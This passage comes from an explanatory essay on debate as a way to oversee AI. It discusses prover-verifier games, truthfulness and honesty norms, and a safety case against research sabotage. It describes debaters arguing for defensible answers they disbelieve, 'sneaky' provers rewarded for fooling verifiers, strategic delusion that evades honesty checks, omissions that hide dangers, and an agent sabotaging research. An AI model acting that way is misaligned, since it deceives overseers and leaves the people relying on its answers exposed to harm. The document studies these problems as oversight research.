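In open consultancy, weak judges tended to accept the model's choice whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they were slightly less accurate when the choice was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. These effects can cancel out in overall accuracy because wrong choices are rarer. Suppose the model is right on 84 questions out of 100. If an opponent lowers the judge's accuracy by 5 percentage points on those questions and raises it by 25 points on the other 16, the judge loses about four correct verdicts and gains about four. But the judge also accepts fewer of the model's mistakes, which matters if the verdicts are used for training.

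This design can't show whether a debater would give up its own answer to please a judge. The researchers reused debates in which they had assigned the sides, and labelled the side that matched the model's direct answer as its choice, so the model never chose a side with a judge in mind. Carro and colleagues did let models choose a side after describing a judge to them, but they used questions without agreed answers and did not train the models. None of the experiments described here includes the full sequence of asking a model what it believes, letting it choose its answer, training it on the verdicts and then asking again.

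The need for an answer key also limits which questions the experiments can cover. Solutions to mathematics and programming problems contain steps that a weak judge can check. Kenton and colleagues expect that on subjective questions, judges will find it harder to tell sound reasoning from merely plausible arguments. The gap could be wider on those questions, but without an answer key nobody could measure it in the same way.

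### The accuracy cost of checkable solutions

Training for a judge's approval might also lower the number of true answers that a model finds. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics problems. Training a model only to get the right answer raised its accuracy but made its solutions long and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, and they became slower and less accurate as training went on, especially on problems that the model could not reliably solve.

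The researchers then trained the model to produce solutions that a much smaller model could check. Each round of training had two stages:

1. The small model, called the verifier, learns from examples with known answers to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The large model, called the prover, learns two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for incorrect ones that the verifier finds convincing.

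The new solutions then became training examples for the next verifier. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became easier for people to check. By the end, the contractors judged the helpful solutions as accurately as the original model's, and many more of the solutions were correct. But *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model solved 60% of problems, compared with 80% for the one trained only for correct answers. This loss is called the legibility tax, where legibility means how easily someone can check a solution.

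The method worked only when the difference in size between the two models was neither too large nor too small. When the verifier was trained with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to check. When the two were the same size, the prover was accurate, but its solutions were still hard to check. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have fixed this. They also suspect that a very limited verifier may be unable to check some solutions at all, which would be a serious problem for an overseer far less capable than the system it judges.

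Kenton and colleagues found a similar drawback when they tried to make solutions easier to check without a critic. They asked the solver to write numbered steps, each with a character limit. Accuracy peaked at a lower level than with free-form solutions and later fell faster. They suspect the format diverted the model's effort from the mathematics.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer. A translator then rewrites its solution so that a small verifier can check it, and is penalised for changing the answer. On new grade-school problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. A single model trained in the ordinary game got 22.3% right.

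Kim and Lee noticed that the translations became shorter and better organised, but did not test whether people could check them. They also point out that the single model had to write its checkable solution without reasoning privately first, which may have caused much of its loss. In that case, the legibility tax would partly reflect the lack of private reasoning, and would be smaller for debaters that reason privately before they write, like those at Google DeepMind.

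Because the work is divided, the solver also has no incentive to prefer an answer that is easy to defend. The verifier may reject a true answer that the translator can't make convincing, but this doesn't teach the solver to give a different one. However, training the solver this way requires someone to know which answers are correct. On questions where people need debate, a trainer could only hope that a solver trained on known answers would remain accurate.

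## Whether a defensible answer the debater does not believe is dishonest or unsafe

Training on a judge's verdicts can lead a debater to give an answer it doesn't believe. Whether this is dishonest depends on how the answer relates to the debater's beliefs and evidence. Safety depends instead on what happens when people act on the answer, which can be harmful or harmless whether or not the debater believes it.

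The three wells illustrate each combination that matters. The clerk trusts the laboratory report, which names the south well, so "south" is the only answer Alice can defend.

| What has happened | The answer Alice gives: "south" | An answer she leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The report is right and Alice trusts it | True and believed | – |
| The report is right, but Alice suspects the east well | True but disbelieved | "East": false but believed |
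| The report is wrong and Alice trusts it | False but believed | "North": true, but nobody suspects it |
| The report is wrong, and Alice rightly suspects the east well | False and disbelieved | "East": true and believed |

In the second row, Alice's own belief is mistaken, but the clerk never hears it because she argues for the answer she can defend in order to win. In the fourth row, she knows the right answer but argues for a wrong one that is easier to defend, so the clerk closes the wrong well.

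### Truthfulness and honesty

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate three properties:

- A truthful system states only what is true.
- An honest system states only what it believes.
- An undeluded system believes only what is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded is truthful. Alice is honest but not truthful when she trusts a wrong report and answers from it. She can also give a truthful answer dishonestly, by naming the right well while suspecting another. Buhl and colleagues use "honesty" to mean outputting correct answers, which is called truthfulness here.

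The second and third definitions assume that a debater has beliefs. Evans and colleagues thought it unclear whether the language models of 2021 did, but expected that attributing beliefs to more advanced systems would become useful. A belief should help predict what the system does when it acts competently, and should correspond to the computations behind its behaviour. If Alice would send her own sampling team to the east well first, we have a reason to say she believes the east well is to blame, whatever she tells the clerk.

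Evans and colleagues advise against making honesty the only rule for AI systems. If a system gains by saying something false and its trainers check only for honesty, it can keep the gain and pass the check by coming to believe the falsehood. They call this strategic delusion. In debate, trainers might penalise Alice whenever a probe indicates that she disbelieves her answer. She could avoid the penalty by saying "east", but then she would lose debates. If training changed her belief to "south", she would win and pass the check, and nobody would suspect the east well any more.

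Their alternative is a standard against negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, made when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Negligence depends on the information the system had, not its motives. Alice's answer "south" isn't negligent, even when it is false, if she has only the report, but it is negligent if she also has a map of cases that makes the east well far more likely. However, applying the standard requires someone to work out which statements are likely to be false, and people turn to debate when they can't do that. Evans and colleagues list debate among the methods that might keep systems truthful on questions beyond human ability.

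They also define an AI system's lies without mentioning belief. A lie is a false statement selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards making it true. One test is how the statement would change if the facts had been different. Suppose the laboratory had found the north well contaminated and nobody had swapped the labels. The report would have listed the north well, and Alice would have answered "north". Her answer follows the facts through the report, so it isn't a lie in this sense even when a mix-up makes it false. Now suppose there is no report and the clerk has always thought the south well was dirty. Alice would say "south" whichever well was to blame. If that answer is false, it is a lie in this sense, even if she has come to believe it. The ordinary definition, which requires liars to disbelieve what they say, can give the opposite result in both cases.

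None of this obliges Alice to mention the east well. Evans and colleagues propose a standard of what they call narrow truthfulness, which almost always lets a system stay silent. A system that says nothing is perfectly truthful and perfectly honest. Broad truthfulness also includes giving clear and informative answers, being open about the limits of one's knowledge, and not using true statements to mislead. Alice falls short of it if she accurately reports the laboratory's finding but leaves out why she doubts it. Evans and colleagues want systems to be broadly truthful too, but consider the idea too vague to enforce. They suggest that users ask a truthful system whether a third party would find its last statement misleading. But if the same clerk rewarded a debater for its reply to that question, the debater would again say whatever it could defend.

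### A teacher who does not believe her lesson

By the definition in *Truthful AI*, anyone who states something they disbelieve is being dishonest. Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, describes speakers for whom that seems too harsh. One is Stella, a devoutly Christian fourth-grade teacher. She believes in creationism on faith, but she recognises that the scientific evidence against it is overwhelming, and she thinks a teacher should present what the evidence best supports. So she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, although she doesn't believe it. Lackey calls this a selfless assertion. Tebben, in *Selfless Assertions and the Knowledge Norm*, quotes its three components, which are roughly these:

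1. The speaker's reasons for not believing the claim have nothing to do with evidence.
2. The speaker is aware that all the available evidence strongly supports the claim.
3. The speaker makes the claim because of that support.

Lackey's rule is that people should assert something only if it is reasonable for them to believe it and they assert it at least partly for that reason. They don't have to believe it.

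Timothy Williamson's rival rule is that one must assert something only if one knows it. Most philosophers think that knowing something requires believing it, so Stella breaks this rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* describes the main evidence for the rule. People challenge an assertion by asking "How do you know?", and the speaker can't acceptably reply that they never claimed to know. It sounds absurd to say "Dogs bark, but I don't believe they do", although both halves could be true. And it seems wrong to tell someone flatly that their lottery ticket will lose before the result is announced, however long the odds, because one doesn't know it will.

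The lottery example matters for sincere debaters too. In an earlier calculation, ten patients' addresses made the east well 98% likely to be the cause. If Alice can rely only on that probability, then under Williamson's rule she should arguably say "very probably the east well" rather than "the east well".

Defenders of the knowledge rule have offered several replies to the Stella case. John Turri gave people similar stories and found that they mostly took the speaker to believe what she said, even when the story stated that she didn't. Tebben objects that people who reject part of the story aren't judging the case Lackey described. Another reply is that Stella speaks for the school system, as a copywriter who praises a toothpaste speaks for the manufacturer. Willard-Kyle, in *Being in a Position to Know is the Norm of Assertion*, counters with a man who has studied the evidence on vaccines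 and autism but, after a family trauma, can't believe what it shows. When he overhears two parents in the street and tells them that there is no connection, his assertion seems proper even though he represents no institution.

Ivan Milić suggests that Stella asserts only that evolution is true according to the best available evidence, which she believes. Tebben imagines her telling her own children about human origins because she wants them to know the truth. If they object that she doesn't believe it herself, she has to defend evolution itself by explaining why evidence settles such questions and faith does not.

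Tebben and Willard-Kyle both link assertion to knowledge without requiring speakers to believe what they assert. Tebben argues that knowing something requires a commitment to its truth, which a speaker can take on by asserting it, so Stella knows what she teaches. Willard-Kyle requires only that speakers be in a position to know what they assert, which is roughly knowledge without the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* reports that philosophers strongly disagree about what the rule for assertion is, and even about whether assertion has a rule of its own.

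### Whether the debater is like the teacher

Suppose Alice says "south" while holding a map of cases that points to the east well. She differs from Stella on all three of Lackey's points: she disbelieves her answer because of evidence, her evidence as a whole does not support it (although the part she shows the clerk does), and she gives it because it wins. Lackey's rule doesn't excuse her, since it isn't reasonable for someone with that map to believe "south". Williamson's and Willard-Kyle's rules also forbid the answer, because someone with that map is in no position to know that the south well is to blame. Philosophers who disagree about Stella can therefore agree that Alice should not give this answer.

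The sentence about dogs suggests a rough way to tell the two cases apart. Stella could add "but I don't believe it myself" and explain why, and her pupils would still have good reason to accept the lesson. If Alice did the same, a clerk who understood the map would reject her answer. If the clerk could not follow the map, Alice could mention it and still win without having hidden anything. But she has little reason to mention it, because Bob might be able to use it.

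Alice is harder to defend as an advocate than a lawyer is. People don't usually call lawyers dishonest for leaving the other side's evidence to the other side, and Irving and colleagues consider legal argument a useful analogy for debate, but a lawyer has to argue for the client, whereas Alice picked "south" herself. If Bob picks it too, neither will bring up the map. The defence also fails if a user takes Alice's opening answer without running a debate, because the user will hear it as a plain statement. It works better for debaters in experiments, when the judge knows that researchers assigned the sides.

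Lackey also has a rule against assertions that the speaker could reasonably expect to mislead. Willard-Kyle objects that the rule makes speakers responsible for their listeners' prejudices. Suppose a woman who studied philosophy mentions her education to men who will assume she went to secretarial school. She has no duty as a speaker to correct them. By the same reasoning, a debater isn't to blame for every wrong conclusion a biased judge draws. But the clerk's mistake about the wells would come from Alice's omission on the question the clerk asked.

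A debater can also resemble Stella. Suppose Alice suspects the east well only because her training data contained many stories about polluted eastern districts, and she recognises that the laboratory report is better evidence. She can then properly say "south" despite her belief, and training her to give defensible answers keeps this quirk of her training data from affecting them. But Stella cares what the evidence supports, whereas Alice's reward would have led her to say "south" even on poor evidence if the clerk had been easy to persuade.

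Knowledge from experience is a harder case. Suppose Alice has seen thousands of outbreaks and is usually right about them, but can't say what her judgment rests on. The Internet Encyclopedia describes a proposal by the philosopher Gerken that speakers must be able to give reasons for believing what they assert, with the standard varying by context. By that rule Alice should not flatly assert "east", even if she is right. Of the rival rules, this one comes about the closest to requiring defensible answers. But the reasons must support the speaker's own belief, so the rule does not permit "south" either. Alice could say that she suspects the east well and can't explain why, which would be true and sincere but would probably lose to a confident "south" from Bob.

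### Silence that costs time and silence that hides a danger

Barnes and Christiano want models to "honestly tell us everything they know", and they consider this a key step for alignment. They are concerned with harm from misaligned aims rather than from incompetence, and they argue as follows:

1. When a misaligned model recommends a dangerous action, it knows what the action will do and that people won't like it.
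2. An overseer who knew everything the model knows would foresee this too.
3. The overseer could then train the model not to recommend or take such actions.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues required less of a debater. They could accept one that honestly admitted ignorance, and they doubted that people would want answers nobody can explain. On both views, successful lies are dangerous. The views differ on whether a debater may hold back a true answer, and the harm from doing so depends on what people do next.

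Suppose a manufacturer asks which of 20 glues will hold two new materials together, and only one will. A model correctly identifies number 14 from patterns in thousands of past results, but it has no argument that a judge would accept, so it answers "I don't know." The manufacturer tests the glues in random order and needs 10.5 tests on average to find the right one, when the model's answer would have reduced that to one. The delay is a loss, but the manufacturer is no worse off than it would have been without the model.

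Suppose a town asks which of two plans will supply more water next year. The model answers that a new deep borehole will, which is true and easy to defend. It also predicts, from a pattern it can't explain, that heavy pumping will draw salt water into the town's other wells within five years. Nobody asked about that, and omitting it doesn't make the model's answer false. The town drills the borehole. This time the model recommended a plan while leaving out its prediction, and the town may end up worse off than if it had never asked.

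Irving and colleagues hoped that an opponent would prevent such outcomes. If Bob proposed something with bad consequences, Alice could warn the judge. But if she can't support the warning, giving it will probably lose her the debate. The overseer could put the burden of proof on the plan, so that nobody drills until a debater has shown that the other wells will stay fresh. This rule would stop the borehole, but also many harmless projects that nobody can show are safe.

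The overseer could also heed unexplained warnings while still refusing unexplained recommendations. Heeding a false warning about the borehole would delay a useful project, whereas ignoring a true one would ruin the town's wells. But if Alice wins whenever she warns against a plan, she will warn against every plan, and the overseer will no longer learn anything from her warnings.

### From winning debates to acceptable behaviour

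Buhl and colleagues set out how a developer might argue from debate training to safe use. Their sketch is a safety case, meaning a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The setting is an AI company that uses an agent for its research, and the main risk is that the agent sabotages this research, for example by producing false results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it run for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and reset the data centre. The argument has four steps:

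1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well makes mistakes in only a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small during use, because developers keep training the agent through debates about its answers and actions.
4. An agent that makes so few mistakes can't cause unacceptable outcomes in this setting.

If training rewards defensibility alone, the second step fails. Buhl and colleagues support that step by comparing debate with a hypothetical procedure that follows every possible argument and counterargument and has simulated human judges decide every line of argument, which would take too much computation to run. They need to show that debate reaches nearly the same answers as this procedure, and that those answers are mostly true. But the procedure only finds answers that these judges still accept after hearing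 every argument. If the judges can't follow any argument for the true answer, or if they share a prejudice against it, even a complete search will end at a false answer, and so will a debate that matches the procedure perfectly.

Buhl and colleagues raise these objections themselves. They think that knowledge learned from examples could be a particular problem in AI research, where it may be hard to defend step by step a sense of which projects are promising. They worry more about false claims with compelling arguments, such as arguments that rely on shifting definitions, because a judge who sees only one part of the argument would miss the shift. They also expect that getting good human judgment, free of systematic error, will be among the hardest parts of the case.

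The other steps can't make up for this failure. An agent that plays the game better finds the defensible answer more reliably, whether or not it is true, and further training keeps the agent giving that answer. The developers would also debate each finished paper several times and use it only if it passed every time, but judges who share a prejudice could pass the same false paper in every round.

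The fourth step depends on the error rate that the second was supposed to guarantee. Suppose a run consists of 200 actions and sabotage takes at least 10 bad ones. If each action independently has a 1% chance of being bad, the chance of 10 or more bad actions is below 1 in 10,000, but at 10% per action it is above 99%. Errors from the judges' blind spots are not independent, however. They would cluster in the runs that touch on a blind spot, so most actions in some runs could be bad even if the average error rate is low.

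The argument does not depend on what the debater believes. An agent that gives a correct answer without believing it counts as honest and does no harm on that question. The agent's actual belief could matter later if the agent acts on it. Buhl and colleagues would hold debates about actions as well as answers, but they leave open how far honest answers lead to aligned actions. Omissions are also a problem for the argument. The debates about a finished paper might test whether it contains untrue claims and whether it is informative about the original question. A paper recommending the borehole could pass both tests without mentioning salt water.

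Buhl and colleagues limit the case to settings where a few mistakes can do only a little damage, and they exclude questions that involve value judgments. Even so, they do not consider the argument strong with the techniques available in 2025. They also consider it safe for a protocol to return no answer when it has no stable argument. As with the glue, this assumes that developers who get no answer can test or wait.

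### The cost of refusing unexplained answers

An overseer who refuses unexplained answers may fall behind one who accepts them. A manufacturer that lets its model choose the glue will usually have a product sooner than one that insists on reasons. Irving and colleagues worried about this because developers are less likely to use a safe method if it makes their systems weaker. Arguing well may take more capacity than knowing the answer, and training that needs human judgments may be slower than practice in a simulated environment. In a later experiment, a model that learned to write checkable solutions to school mathematics problems solved fewer of them.

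Irving and colleagues gave two reasons why the disadvantage might be small. Training a system to answer directly often requires a second network to assist it anyway, and a strong system might look for objections to its own view without being told to, because doing so is a good way to think. Their case for waiting until systems can explain their answers also assumes that the delay is acceptable.

Whether refusing unexplained answers is acceptable depends partly on rivals, who may not wait for explanations. But an overseer doesn't have to refuse every unexplained answer. The manufacturer can test glue 14 whatever the model's reasons, and if it does, it loses almost nothing to its competitor. Refusing puts an overseer at a greater disadvantage when people can neither follow an argument nor test the answer before they act. A rival that accepts such answers gains if its model reports what it knows,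 but if the model reports what people would believe, as the human simulator does, the rival could be badly misled and have no way to notice in time.

The argument for waiting applies better to recommendations than to warnings. A town can postpone a borehole until somebody explains why it is safe. But if the town is already pumping, and the model's unexplained forecast is the only sign that salt water is approaching, the town could lose its other wells while it waits for an explanation.
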